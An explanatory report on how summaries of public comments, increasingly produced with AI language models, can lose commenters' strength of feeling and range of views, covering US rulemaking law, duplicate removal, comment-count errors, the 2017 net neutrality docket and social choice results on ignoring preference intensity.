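# AI summaries of public comments and the loss of preference intensity

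## What public comments are and what strength of feeling means

A public comment is a written statement that a person or an organisation sends to a public body about a decision the body has not yet made. Comments range from a single line to hundreds of pages with data attached. When thousands arrive, the people who make the decision rarely read them all, and instead read a summary prepared by staff, contractors or, increasingly, artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The wording of that summary determines much of what they learn about how strongly the commenters felt and how much they differed from one another.

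### Who reads the summary

The most formal setting is notice-and-comment rulemaking, the procedure US federal agencies use to turn statutes into detailed regulations. The agency publishes a proposed rule, invites the public to send "written data, views, or arguments", considers the comments, and issues the final rule with a statement of its reasons (Corcoran, 2023, *Preserving Democratic Legitimacy in the Application of A.I. to Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking*). Comment periods usually last 30 to 60 days, though a complex proposal can stay open for 180 days or more (Office of the Federal Register, 2013, *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process*). The comments go into the docket, the public file of the proposed rule.

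The number of comments varies enormously between agencies. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) covers 42.3 million comments sent to 44 agencies between 2016 and 2026. Of these, 30.6 million comments went to the Federal Communications Commission and 18 comments went to the National Institutes of Health.

According to *What Happens to a Public Comment After It Is Submitted* (Gehrke and Paz, 2024), the staff who draft a rule at the Environmental Protection Agency also manage the comments on it. Staff or hired contractors group the form letters, split long comments into parts and match each part to the section of the rule it would change, so that the specialist on that section can deal with it. The agency's lawyers separately look for language that hints at a lawsuit. Contractors know the rule less well than its drafters, and sometimes misread a comment or file part of it in the wrong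 place. The agency can then drop the proposal, change it or go ahead, but it is not allowed to decide by counting comments for and against.

Public comments change rules. Spangher and colleagues used language models to match comments with the provisions that agencies later rewrote. They found that the agency had adopted the commenter's wording directly in 10.8% of cases, and in 26% of cases where the provision was new. At least seven federal agencies now report using AI tools to help analyse comments.

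Other governments consult more loosely. Typically a ministry publishes a plan with a questionnaire, civil servants analyse the answers, and ministers decide whether to amend the plan, abandon it or take it to parliament. In October 2023 a British consultation that covered disposable vapes drew 118,756 responses. The health department judged 76% of them fraudulent, and almost all of the fake ones chose multiple-choice answers against the plans. Of the valid responses, 79.6% supported the measures on disposable vapes, but a raw count would have shown a majority against them. *How reliable is public consultation in the age of AI?* (Black, 2026) takes these figures from a newspaper report on a University of Edinburgh study. Australian officials are learning to use AI to analyse consultation responses. Beth Simone Noveck, who helped develop a course for them, writes in Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's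 Compression Problem* that classifying and summarising public input once took teams days or weeks and can now take hours.

Legislators get comments too, mostly as mail. In the US Congress, staff log each contact by topic and count how often each topic comes up, according to LegBranch's *Staff perspectives on the state of constituent correspondence in the U.S. Congress*. The tally shapes the reply letters, and the member hears of it through mail reports or in conversation with policy staff. LegBranch considers these reports and conversations a poor way to carry constituents' opinions into policy. Legislative committees also invite written submissions to their inquiries. Committee staff summarize the submissions, and members use the summary when they write recommendations to the government.

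The newest setting is the online deliberation platform, a website or app where participants post opinions and react to other people's. Consultation Guru's *AI can hear what is said. But who is it listening to …?* (2026) lists Pol.is, Go Vocal, Remesh and Cortico among them. The summary's reader is usually the council, ministry or company that commissioned the exercise, which normally treats the result as advice. Sometimes the participants read the summary too. Dembrane, a European product, transcribes small-group conversations and can produce an analysis while people are still in the room to dispute it.

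These readers want different things. A specialist at an agency needs arguments and facts that bear on one section of a rule. A member of Congress who faces re-election has reason to want to know how many constituents care and how strongly. A summary that serves one well may be nearly useless to the other.

### Stance, reasons, prevalence and intensity

Suppose an aviation regulator proposes to let cargo planes land at a small regional airport between midnight and 5 a.m., and two neighbours write in. Dale writes, "I'd rather keep the night closure. The planes can be a bit noisy." Ruth writes, "Please don't do this. We live under the flight path, my son has epilepsy, and a broken night brings on his seizures. We would have to move."

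Stance is whether a comment supports, opposes or does neither. Dale and Ruth both oppose, and both complain of noise, so a hurried sorter could file their comments together even though Ruth's reason is really medical. Corcoran notes that many real comments give only a stance, in a brief statement of approval or disapproval with no rationale.

Prevalence is how many commenters hold a view, and it can only be found by counting across letters. If 300 people write much as Dale did and ten write much as Ruth did, then 310 people object to the noise. That total leaves out the main difference between the two neighbours, which is that Ruth would sell the house over the noise while Dale would only grumble and turn over in bed. They differ in preference intensity, or strength of feeling, which is how much a person cares about an outcome, as distinct from which side they are on.

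Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten (2024), in *Who cares?*, represent a person's stance on a proposed change and its intensity with a single number, *u*, between −1 and 1. The sign of *u* is the stance, and its absolute value, |*u*|, is the intensity. The closer *u* is to 1, the more likely the person is to take costly action in favour of the change; the closer to −1, the more likely they are to take costly action against it. If Dale is at −0.1 and Ruth is at −0.9, a count of opponents uses only the signs and comes to two, just as it would if both were at −0.1.

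Some methods of consultation don't collect |*u*|. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), participants choose between two policy proposals at a time, and each proposal's score is its win rate, the share of its pairings in which people chose it. A grudging choice therefore counts as much as a passionate one. Free text at least lets people show how much they care.

### Signs of strong feeling in a text

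Nobody can observe *u* directly. A reader has to infer it, and every clue in a comment can mislead.

The most direct sign of how strongly a commenter feels is an explicit statement, such as "I strongly oppose this". Survey researchers have relied on such statements for decades, with some success, because people who say they feel strongly are more likely to act on their opinions. But saying so takes no effort. Cavaillé and colleagues point out that partisans may claim a strong view out of loyalty, and that "extremely important" does not mean the same thing to everyone.

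To compare ways of measuring strength of feeling, researchers randomly assigned a representative sample of Americans to three ways of answering questions on ten policies. One group said how strongly they favoured or opposed each policy. A second group also rated how important each policy was to them personally. The third group had 100 credits to buy votes for or against the policies. The cost was the square of the number of votes on a policy, so one vote cost one credit and three cost nine. Respondents then had chances to act, for example by donating to a gun-control organisation or writing to a senator about the minimum wage. Answers to the plain question were reasonably good at identifying who acted. Adding the importance rating improved on this, and the vote budget gave the most consistent improvement.

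A person who writes to an agency can "strongly oppose" every rule in the Federal Register, since there is no limit on how often they can say it. The wording may also not be their own. *Public Pressure*, a study of millions of comments on draft US rules, cites a World Wildlife Federation form letter that already included the phrase "I strongly support".

Ruth describes her stakes, meaning what she stands to lose, and most readers would find that more convincing than a statement that she feels strongly. But some people with a great deal to lose write flatly about it, and a trade association can describe ruinous losses even if no one there feels strongly about them. Readers also can't easily check her story. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure, warns about comments filed under the names of people who never sent them. In *Managing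 Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021), ACUS observes that false attribution does particular damage when the supposed author claims first-hand knowledge.

Emotional language is the easiest sign of strong feeling for software to detect. Agencies can run sentiment analysis, which estimates the attitude a text expresses, usually as positive or negative. This measures tone, which may not match how much the commenter cares about the rule. Someone can be furious with the agency and barely care about the rule, while a person brought up to write formal letters may mention their worst fear only in passing.

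Effort is another sign of strong feeling. *Public Pressure* treats a mass comment campaign, an organised drive that produces many identical or nearly identical comments, as something like a petition, because it captures intensity by showing how many people will take the time to respond. Legislators' offices seem to reason similarly. Faunalytics' *Communicating With U.S. Legislators* reports that personalised messages from constituents have the most impact on state legislative offices. But effort also depends on free time and help. Just 100 advocacy organisations mobilised more than 80% of the comments in *Public Pressure*, and readers can't tell from the text of a signed form letter whether the signer cared little or had little time.

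Length is also an unreliable sign of strong feeling, and differences in money make it less reliable. Ruth's comment is about thirty words long, while industry groups and large environmental organisations write long, detailed comments partly to prepare for later lawsuits, as Gehrke and Paz explain. Polish is unreliable too, because writing quality varies with language background, access to education and practice, as Kim, Janssen and colleagues (2026) note in *All Public Voices Are Equal, But Are Some More Equal Than Others*.

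### How software reads comments

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on a vast amount of text to predict the next word or fragment of a word. Given a comment and an instruction such as "say in one sentence what this person wants", it produces an answer one word or fragment at a time. With a different instruction, it will label the comment "oppose" or choose a theme for it from a list. When it summarises, it usually composes new sentences instead of copying sentences from the comments, so its adjectives and verbs may differ from the commenters'.

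An embedding is a list of numbers, often hundreds or thousands of them, that represents a text. A model computes the numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Each text can be pictured as a point in space, with complaints about aircraft noise in one area and complaints about airport parking in another. Researchers often measure closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. Kim and colleagues removed comments that were more than 95% similar on this measure as near-duplicates. Embeddings also make large searches practical. For each agency response, Spangher and colleagues retrieved the 500 closest claims from commenters, then used slower models to compare them more finely. Which texts come out as close depends on how the embedding model was trained. If topic dominates, Dale's and Ruth's comments will be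 close together because both wrote about planes at night.

After collecting comments, a public body usually summarizes them in three steps. First, staff or software remove the duplicates, or keep one copy of each form letter and record how many were received. They then assign each comment, or each part of a long one, to one or more themes from a list, which is called theme mapping, and count the comments under each theme. Finally, a person or an LLM writes the summary from the themes, the counts and perhaps a few sample comments. The official who reads the summary may never see an original comment.

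### Two different losses

A summary of public comments can flatten intensity, so that strong and weak feelings read alike. It can also reduce viewpoint diversity, the range of positions and reasons in the comments, and either loss can happen without the other.

The airport docket might also include comments from a flower importer who wants the night flights because her stock wilts in the afternoon heat, and a retired air traffic controller who thinks the tower has too few staff at night. One summary might read, "Commenters raised noise, health, tower staffing and the needs of importers." A reader would learn every reason but not that one family expects to leave its home. Another might read, "Residents pleaded with the regulator to stop the flights, and some said they would have to move." This version conveys how strongly the residents feel but omits the importer and the controller.

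The two losses also have different causes. A summary loses intensity when its writer picks mild verbs or when a tally gives every comment equal weight. Diversity is lost when space is short or the list of themes has no place for an unusual reason. Fixing one loss can make the other worse, since quoting Ruth in full uses the line needed for the controller's comment.

Identifying stance accurately does not guard against either problem. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) gave four LLMs the same 1,260 comments on a US rule about which foods shops must stock if they accept food-assistance benefits. On 150 comments that the researchers had labelled by hand, all four models identified the stance correctly about 93% to 96% of the time. Yet when the models named the main arguments in their own words, one produced 137 distinct themes on average and another 237. An official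 would have got nearly the same tally of support and opposition from any of the four, but a noticeably different picture of why people held those positions. Some of that gap may come from wording, because two labels can name the same idea, but a check on stance would not show whether it does.

A summary can lose a minority view and strength of feeling at the same time. A minority view is a position or reason that few commenters hold, and sometimes those few have the most at stake. If Ruth is the only person on the docket who mentions seizures, a summary that leaves out the medical reason also leaves out the strongest feeling anyone expressed.

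## Whether strength of feeling should count in a decision

Leaving Ruth's plea out of a summary matters only if the official who reads the summary could properly have used the plea. The official might treat strength of feeling as a weight, counting Ruth's opposition for more than Dale's, or as evidence that something in her letter may deserve a closer look. Most objections to counting intensity apply to using it as a weight and have little bearing on using it as evidence.

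### What US agencies owe to commenters

The Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute behind notice-and-comment rulemaking, requires agencies to consider the comments they receive but doesn't explicitly require them to respond. The Supreme Court added that duty in *Perez v. Mortg. Bankers Ass'n* (2015), writing that an agency "must consider and respond to significant comments". Levin (2025) explains in *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments* that courts had for decades treated a failure to respond as a sign that a rule was arbitrary, and that the 2015 opinion made responding a separate requirement. An agency that has to write a reply has to think about the comment first, and the people who lose at least get an explanation.

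A comment's significance does not depend on how many people made the point or how strongly they felt about it. Courts usually ask whether the comment is relevant and whether the agency would have to change the rule if it accepted the point. Agencies need not answer comments that are obscure, purely speculative or buried in a long advocacy document. The test is otherwise imprecise. Levin describes two federal appeals courts that disagreed about a land conservancy's comment on a tax rule for land donated for conservation. One held that the Treasury had answered the comment too briefly, while the other held that it needed no answer because it raised general worries without engaging with the provision at issue.

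A single comment can be enough to stop a rule. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court halted an Environmental Protection Agency air-pollution plan. The agency had proposed it for 23 states, but after legal disputes it would have applied to only 12. Industry commenters had objected that the plan would no longer be cost-effective with fewer states, and the majority found that the agency had given no reasoned response. The four dissenters replied that only one comment in a large file had raised the objection, and that it had done so ambiguously. An accurate tally of support and opposition would not have helped the agency. Ascher (2026), in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, notes that one proposal might draw thousands of significant comments, and that a court can strike down a rule if the agency fails to respond to them.

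Agencies may not decide by the number of comments, which is also a poor guide to public opinion because, as Corcoran points out, comments over-represent well-organised interests. ACUS declined to say what consideration, if any, agencies should give to the number of comments on each side. One of its senior fellows, Randolph May, attached a statement endorsing a colleague's worry that the public mistakes rulemaking for a "plebiscite". The Regulatory Transparency Project's *Public Input in Agency Rulemaking* likewise says that members of the public tend to see commenting as voting, while regulators value comments for technical information.

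Weighting the comments by intensity would not fix this. Most people with a mild opinion about night flights never write to the regulator, so those who do are already partly self-selected by how much they care. Giving extra weight to the most vehement of them would count strength of feeling a second time.

### Whether comments change rules

An agency can respond fully to a comment and still reject it. Spangher and colleagues' figures on adopted wording suggest that comments have some effect, but it is harder to establish which ones do.

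Chicago Booth's *Banking on Climate* describes a study by Rimmy Tomy and Kirill Skobelev, who collected 581 comments on 2023 guidance from three US bank regulators about climate-related risks at banks with more than $100 billion in assets. An LLM scored each comment from 1, strong opposition to climate action, to 5, strong advocacy of it. Human auditors scored a random selection, and their scores largely matched the model's. Private individuals, who made up 58.5% of the commenters, averaged close to 5. Banks and banking associations, together about 21%, averaged below 3. The researchers then compared the draft with the final text and found that the regulators' revisions were less likely to reflect the more pro-climate comments.

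The study can't show that passionate comments don't work, because its scale combines stance and strength. A score of 5 means strong feeling on one side, and a banker furious about the guidance would score 1. The two sides also raised different issues, with low scorers writing about regulatory costs and community banks and high scorers about fossil fuel investment and fair lending. The comments also addressed supervisory guidance rather than a rule. The result shows which side did badly in one proceeding. To isolate intensity, researchers would have to compare strong and mild comments from the same side that made the same argument.

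Holm and Goodwin (2025), in *Beyond Notice-and-Comment*, cite earlier research that documents extensive influence by organised groups before and during the comment period. To explain it, they draw on a 1995 book by the political scientists Bruce Williams and Albert Matheny, which distinguishes three ways of arguing about a rule. "Managerial" arguments rely on technical expertise, "pluralist" arguments balance competing interests, and "communitarian" arguments draw on a community's history and circumstances, often by telling stories. Courts generally fault agencies only for ignoring technical or interest-balancing arguments. Agencies therefore have little incentive to take lived experience seriously, though it is mostly what ordinary people have to offer.

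This weakens the claim that judging comments purely on substance is neutral. A trade association can hire an engineer to turn its interests into a significant comment, while Ruth has only a letter about her son. The association can also send many comments, and Levin reports the argument that well-funded groups bombard agencies with them for strategic advantage.

### The intense minority

A list of reasons understates cases like Ruth's. "Night flights may affect health" is accurate, but it covers both a man who sleeps badly in summer and a boy with epilepsy, and it gives the official no reason to ask which. The plea does give the official a reason to ask. It can also point to reliance, meaning plans people have built around the present rule. A neighbour who bought a house because the airport closed at midnight stands to lose more than one who never noticed the closure, though a sorter would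 file both their comments under noise.

Strong feeling is also a clue that a burden falls unevenly. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this point for pairwise choices. If an organiser asks each person to choose between two options only once, then with enough people and well-chosen questions the organiser can work out which option gives the highest average welfare, but can't learn how unequally that welfare is spread, however many people answer. Two choices per person are enough to reveal this, and so is a single choice if the person also indicates whether the preference is strong. The proof assumes that people's preferences follow a simple mathematical form and that, unlike in a docket, the organiser is free to pick the questions. But a tally of one "support" or "oppose" per commenter contains no more information than the single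 choices that the proof shows are insufficient.

Democratic theorists call this difficulty the intensity problem. In *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956), Robert Dahl asked whether majority rule still makes sense when the minority cares far more about its choice than the majority cares about the opposite one. He doubted that any constitutional rule could solve it, partly because nobody can observe another person's feelings directly. Willmoore Kendall and George Carey returned to the problem in *The "Intensity" Problem and Democratic Theory* (1968).

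The usual argument for protecting an intense minority is that doing so spares the minority a large loss while the majority gives up little. A more practical argument is that people who keep losing on what matters most to them may stop accepting the results. Neither argument shows that the minority is right, so somebody still has to look at what the feeling is about. In 1956 a great many white Southerners felt intensely about keeping segregation, and the strength of that feeling gave them no claim to have their way.

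### Seventy mild supporters and thirty strong opponents

Strength of feeling can make a large difference to a decision. Suppose 100 people comment on a rule, and each person's feeling about it is scored from −5 to +5. Seventy favour the rule at +1, and thirty oppose it at −4.

The rule wins 70 to 30 by count but loses by average. The supporters contribute +70 and the opponents −120, so the total is −50 and the mean is −0.5.

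Now suppose the official reads in a summary that the opponents had "some concerns" and scores each of them at −1. The opponents' contribution shrinks to −30, the total becomes +40, and the mean becomes +0.4.

| What the official sees | Supporters | Opponents | Count | Mean | Spread (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The comments themselves | 70 at +1 | 30 at −4 | 70 to 30 in favour | −0.5 | 2.3 |
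| A summary with "some concerns" | 70 at +1 | 30 at −1 | 70 to 30 in favour | +0.4 | 0.9 |

The summary has every stance right, but the mean changes sign if the official's impression of the opponents is milder than about −2.3, and softening a verb or two might be enough to cause that. The spread also falls by more than half, so an official who cared about unequal burdens but not averages would be misled too.

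### Comparing feelings between people

The mean in this example is meaningful only if the numbers are comparable between people, so that one person's −4 is four times as far from indifference as another person's +1, and no instrument can confirm that they are. Suppose the opponents habitually talk in superlatives, and their −4 is what a supporter would call −2. On the supporters' scale the total is then 70 − 60, and the mean is +0.1, which favors the rule even though the comments are the same.

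Researchers who collect human ratings to train AI systems face the same problem. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, point out that ratings are not true quantities, so an answer rated one out of five is not a fifth as good as one rated five. They asked five people to compare more than 25,000 pairs of AI answers and say how much they would pay to get the better answer instead of the other. They also proposed dividing each person's figures by that person's standard deviation, so that someone who names large sums for everything doesn't dominate the combined data.

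That correction needs many judgements from each person, but most commenters write only once. It also assumes that everyone's feelings vary by about the same amount, which is part of the dispute. Using money to decide whose interests should prevail raises another problem, because a rich household can offer more than a poor one for the same night's sleep.

Measuring tone does not solve the problem. The Technology Policy Institute's *Critiques of 2017 FCC Comment Process Also Apply to 2014* took the larger number of comments on net neutrality in 2017 as a sign that more people cared about the issue than before. To find out whether people also cared more intensely, it scored the positivity of the language in samples of comments. The distinction is good, but the scores measure tone, and the commenters in 2014 and 2017 may simply have written differently.

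If strength of feeling earns weight, people have a reason to exaggerate it. Thirty opponents whose true feeling is −1 can lower the mean from +0.4 to −0.5 by writing as if it were −4. If the supporters all respond by writing as though they were at +2, the mean rises to +0.2. People who describe their feelings accurately lose influence. Quadratic voting discourages exaggeration by giving each person a limited vote budget, but people writing comments have no such limit.

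These objections rule out precise weights. No official should add up numbers like those in the table and let the total decide a rule. But the objections are much weaker against rough comparisons, which people make all the time. Few people would deny that we can tell whether Ruth has more at stake than Dale.

Commenters also gain less by exaggerating when the official treats strength of feeling as evidence. An exaggerated plea may lead the official to ask for details, but the commenter gains nothing if those details are thin.

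### What ballots lose without intensity

Social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, has a way to measure the loss from ignoring strength of feeling. It represents voters and options as points in a space. The distance between a voter and an option measures how bad that option would be for the voter, so people prefer the options closest to them. The social cost of an option is the sum of its distances from all the voters, and the best option is the one with the lowest sum.

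A voting rule uses only the ballots, not the distances, and many different sets of distances fit the same ballots. The metric distortion of a rule is the largest possible ratio of the social cost of the option it picks to the social cost of the best option, across all elections and all sets of distances that fit the ballots. A rule with distortion 1 would always pick the best option.

When ballots contain only rankings, no deterministic rule (one without randomness) can guarantee a distortion below 3. The Plurality Matching rule guarantees a distortion of at most 3, so this is the lowest possible guarantee for such rules.

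Abbaszadeh, Ansarifar and colleagues (2026), in *Metric Distortion with Preference Intensities*, study ballots on which voters can also mark a preference as strong. A voter strongly prefers one option to the next if their distance to the preferred option is at most α times their distance to the other, where α is between 0 and 1. At α = 0.5, the preferred option is at most half as far away.

Their *price of ignoring intensities* compares two decision-makers facing the same election. One sees only the rankings, the other sees the marks too, and each makes the choice with the best guarantee available. The price is the first one's worst-case ratio divided by the second one's, in the election where this comes out largest. If marking is voluntary and there are *m* options, then for every α from 0 to 1 the price is at least

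3 / (2α^⌊*m*/2⌋ + 1),

where ⌊*m*/2⌋ is half of *m*, rounded down. For two options and α = 0.5 that is 3 / (2 × 0.5 + 1), or 1.5.

The proof uses an election with two voters, who in the airport example could be Ruth and the flower importer. Ruth prefers to keep the night closure and marks her preference as strong. The importer prefers night flights but does not mark that preference as strong.

- **Rankings only.** The official sees one voter on each side. Suppose the choice falls on night flights. The ballots fit a world in which Ruth is at distance 0 from the closure and 2 from the flights, while the importer is at distance 1 from both. The flights then cost 3 in total and the closure would have cost 1, so the ratio is 3.
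- **Rankings and marks.** An official who sees Ruth's mark keeps the closure. This can also be a mistake, because the importer may feel strongly and have left the box blank. At worst, Ruth is at 0.5 from the closure and 1 from the flights, and the importer is at 0 from the flights and 1.5 from the closure. The closure costs 2, the flights would have cost 1, and the ratio is 2.

The 1.5 is 3 divided by 2. An official who broke the tie the other way would run the same risk if the roles were reversed and the importer, not Ruth, made the mark.

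The bound depends on how "strong" is defined. At α = 1 the formula gives 1, meaning no loss, and as α approaches 0 it rises towards 3. The bound also rises if voters have to mark every strong preference, because the importer's blank box would then prove that the preference was mild. In the same case, the paper's bound for mandatory marking is about 2.14. With voluntary marking, the best guarantee across all elections remains 3, because the voters might all leave the boxes blank. When voters do mark strong preferences, ignoring those marks can lead to a much worse decision.

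The theorem concerns the worst case for ballots. It does not estimate how often ignoring intensity leads to a bad decision, and it does not cover a written summary that turns a plea into a concern. It also assumes that Ruth's distance and the importer's are in the same units, so that they can be added, and that every mark is truthful. Critics of weighting dispute these assumptions. Someone who rejects comparisons between people has no reason to give weight to the 1.5. For someone who accepts even rough comparisons, the theorem shows that discarding honest information about strength can lead to worse decisions.

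### Regulators, legislators and deliberation platforms

A regulator has to defend a rule with reasons that a court will accept, and the opponents' greater anger is not such a reason. If an agency in the 70/30 example withdrew its rule because of the −0.5, it would invite a lawsuit. Ruth's plea is still useful to the airport regulator as evidence. It might lead the regulator to find out how many households under the flight path include someone with a similar condition, and whether quieter aircraft or a later start would help. The answers can go into the statement of reasons.

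Another consideration for regulators is the "right to be taken seriously", an idea Corcoran takes from the law professor Jonathan Weinberg. Under it, the government's attention to a comment has value for the commenter, whether or not it improves the decision. By that standard, a reply that lists Ruth's letter under concerns about noise is inadequate even if the final rule is right. According to Levin, Weinberg concluded that rulemaking cannot give everyone an equal say, because officials give the most attention to industry and other experienced participants.

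Legislators, by contrast, can vote without publishing reasons and answer for their votes at the next election, so they are free to let their constituents' strength of feeling sway them directly. They can do this without measuring it, by giving way on a bill their voters mildly favour in return for support on one their voters badly want. The danger is that a small, well-organised group with a lot at stake will repeatedly get its way, while millions of others each lose a little and never write in.

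Legislators' offices have no legal duty to handle strong feeling in a particular way. Corcoran writes that early Congresses had citizens' petitions read aloud on the floor and answered most of them with written reports. Courts today do not interpret the right to petition as requiring the government to listen or respond.

Whether strength of feeling should count on an online deliberation platform depends on what the organiser wants the exercise to achieve. If the aim is to find proposals that nearly everyone can live with, strong opposition matters more than strong enthusiasm, and a summary that softens it defeats the purpose. If the aim is to rank projects for a limited budget, strength of feeling on both sides is relevant. Some organisers mainly want people to reason with one another. Corcoran calls the theory behind this civic republicanism, which holds that a decision is legitimate because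 the people it affects have exchanged reasons, not because someone has added up their preferences. On that view, the right response to a vehement post is to ask its author what is at stake.

Platforms also design their own questions, so they can ask people how much they care instead of inferring it from adjectives, an option that agencies and legislators' offices mostly lack. If strength of feeling will count, participants need to know how before they start writing, because people will word their posts differently once they learn that vehemence counts.

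## Form letters, duplicates and comments written with AI

Staff or software usually shrink a large docket before anyone summarises it, and some signs of strong feeling disappear at that point. Most dockets are small enough to read in full. Significant rules from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) drew 25 comments on average in 1989, and Corcoran writes that the typical number is still much closer to 25 than to the totals that make the news. But very large dockets are becoming more common. Marcum and Paine (2026), in *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, counted the comments published on Regulations.gov, the website that more than 200 federal agencies use. Rulemaking dockets there gained about 279,000 comments a year between 2008 and 2015, and 1.52 million a year between 2016 and 2025. The growth came mainly from a few dockets with huge organised responses, not from agencies opening more dockets.

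### How software removes duplicates

Suppose Ruth instead sends the airport regulator a 300-word form letter that a residents' group drafted against the night flights. In total, 10,200 people send the letter. Of these, 10,000 leave it unchanged and 200, including Ruth, add something personal. Ruth pastes her 27-word plea at the end.

The software starts with exact matching. It strips out names, addresses and stray spaces, then looks for identical texts. This reduces the 10,000 unchanged letters to one. Ruth's letter stays separate because even one extra word prevents an exact match.

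Near-duplicate matching catches letters like hers. The software treats any two texts whose cosine similarity is above a chosen threshold as the same comment. To see what the 95% threshold that Kim and colleagues used would do to Ruth, represent each letter by a simple list of how often each word occurs. If no word occurs twice, the similarity between a letter of *n* words and a copy with *k* words added is

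√(*n* / (*n* + *k*)).

With *n* = 300 and *k* = 27, the similarity is about 0.958, so the software merges Ruth's letter with the rest. It would have stayed separate if she had added 33 words instead of 27. The formula counts the added words but ignores their meaning, so a line about seizures lowers the similarity no more than an equally long line about the weather. Embeddings don't follow this formula, but 300 shared words will usually outweigh 27 new ones with embeddings too.

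The software then joins matching pairs into groups. If it accepts chains of matches, a group can include letters whose similarity to each other is below the threshold. For example, letter A may be 95% similar to B, and B 95% similar to C, while A and C are only 80.5% similar.

Finally, the software keeps one letter from each group. If it picks at random, it will pick an unchanged letter 98% of the time. What the official can learn about the campaign then depends on what else the agency keeps.

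| What the agency keeps | Entries from the campaign | Senders the official can see | Personal additions the official can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every letter | 10,200 | 10,200 | 200 |
| One copy of each distinct text | 201 | 201 | 200 |
| One letter for the whole group | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One letter and the group's size | 1 | 10,200 | 0 |
| One letter, the group's size and the added text | 1 | 10,200 | 200 |

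Suppose the docket also contains 300 letters that people wrote themselves, 180 for the flights and 120 against. An official who sees one campaign entry without its size will count 180 supporters and 121 opponents. If the entry includes the size, the official will count 10,320 opponents. The regulator may not decide by either total, but the smaller one doesn't show that thousands of people took the trouble to comment.

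Personal additions to form letters matter more for intensity than the size of the campaign. If ten of the 200 people who made additions wrote that they would have to move, the regulator can ask about those ten households. It would not learn about them from the figure of 10,200.

If Ruth had written alone, her letter would not have matched any others, but a length filter might have removed it. Kim and colleagues excluded comments of fewer than 50 words. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of the evidence that commenters cite, excluded comments shorter than two pages, on the grounds that short comments rarely have much substance. That removed 10,452 comments, of which about 80% were from individuals and nearly all the rest were form comments. The filter is reasonable for a study of citations, but an agency that used it to prepare a docket for summary would lose most comments from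 people who write the way Ruth does.

### What agencies keep

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how ten agencies handle duplicate comments. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2019) shows that they count duplicates differently. The Department of Labor counts a letter with many signers as one comment, but counts each copy if the signers send it separately. The EPA counts every signature. If the residents' group had gathered its members' names on one letter, the Department of Labor would have counted one comment and the EPA would have counted 10,200.

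The Securities and Exchange Commission posts one example from each set of duplicates, along with the total. Its officials told GAO that they post a letter separately if it adds a distinguishing argument. A letter mentioning Ruth's seizures might qualify, but a neighbour's letter that added only "this would break my heart" probably would not. The Wage and Hour Division kept all of the almost 18,000 duplicates from one campaign but grouped them into ten attachments, most of which held about 2,000 letters.

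The worst case was a docket at the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services. Staff entered more than 37,000 duplicates separately, with each sender's name in the title, but attached a copy of the same person's letter to every entry. GAO found that the agency had not kept any changes the other senders might have made, so a language model working from that docket would receive the same letter 37,000 times.

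Six of the ten agencies keep some duplicates that they don't post on the website, for instance in email archives. Staff can go back to these letters, but an outside researcher who downloads the public docket won't have them.

The reported size of a campaign can also be wrong. Until September 2026, anyone who attached a file to a comment on Regulations.gov could enter the number of people it represented, up to 999,999, and the site added that number to the docket's total. Marcum and Haddad (2026) report in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* that they tested this on a land management docket, and the total rose from 310 to over a million by the next day. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a proposal about federal grants, when the true figure was about 164,000. The General Services Administration, which runs the site, removed the field for this number on September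 4 but did not correct the old totals.

Some large gaps between the number of comments received and the number posted have an innocent explanation. The EPA received 121,798 comments on a rule about which waters federal law protects, and posted 2,095. Marcum and Haddad attribute much of the difference to 47 posted letters, each representing a whole campaign.

### The case for collapsing duplicates

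Without duplicate removal, a campaign can crowd other comments out of a sample. The airport docket now holds 10,500 comments. If the regulator gives a language model a random sample of 100, about 97 will be campaign letters. The flower importer's comment, one of the 300 from outside the campaign, has about a 1% chance of being included. If the campaign is reduced to a single entry, the docket has 301 entries and the importer's chance rises to 33%. Duplicate removal therefore protects viewpoint diversity, at least compared with treating every copy as a separate comment.

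Grouping duplicate letters also limits the advantage of being organised. A residents' group with a mailing list can produce thousands of letters in a weekend, while people who care just as much but have no group produce one each. Marcum and Paine, who both answered public comments in earlier federal jobs, warn that a high total can hide the few comments with information an agency could use to improve the rule.

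Critics worry that agencies will dismiss mass comment campaigns altogether. An essay from the Center for Progressive Reform, a regulatory think tank, argues that agencies should take mass expressions of public preference more seriously. Comment counts can also be useful to an agency that never treats them as votes. In GAO's survey of 52 rule-writing offices, reported in *Federal Rulemaking* (2020), one agency said that the number of comments on an issue can help it spot drafting or compliance problems.

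The argument that duplicates bury other comments is a good reason to put the residents' letter in the reading pile only once. It doesn't justify deleting the figure of 10,200 or the 200 additions, since keeping them doesn't displace the importer's comment.

### The 2017 net neutrality docket

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from slowing or blocking websites and apps. It received more than 22 million comments. The New York Attorney General's office later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake, as Arbel (2021) reported for the Associated Press. About 8.5 million came from a campaign for repeal that the broadband industry funded, and about 7.7 million apparently came from one college student who wanted to keep the rules, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net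 Neutrality*.

The number of comments was a very poor guide to how strongly people felt. The student used a script to submit 7.7 million comments, which show at most that one person cared enough to write it.

The fakes were easy to find because they were so repetitive. The think tank Brookings notes that only 6% of 21.7 million comments were unique and that seven texts made up 38% of the total. But many real people also sent shared text. Roughly 4 million comments were genuine, while only about 1.3 million were unique. Even if every unique comment was genuine, at least 2.7 million or so genuine comments must have repeated wording found elsewhere in the docket. Discarding every repetitive comment would therefore have removed most of the genuine ones along with the fakes.

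### What the Administrative Conference recommended in 2021

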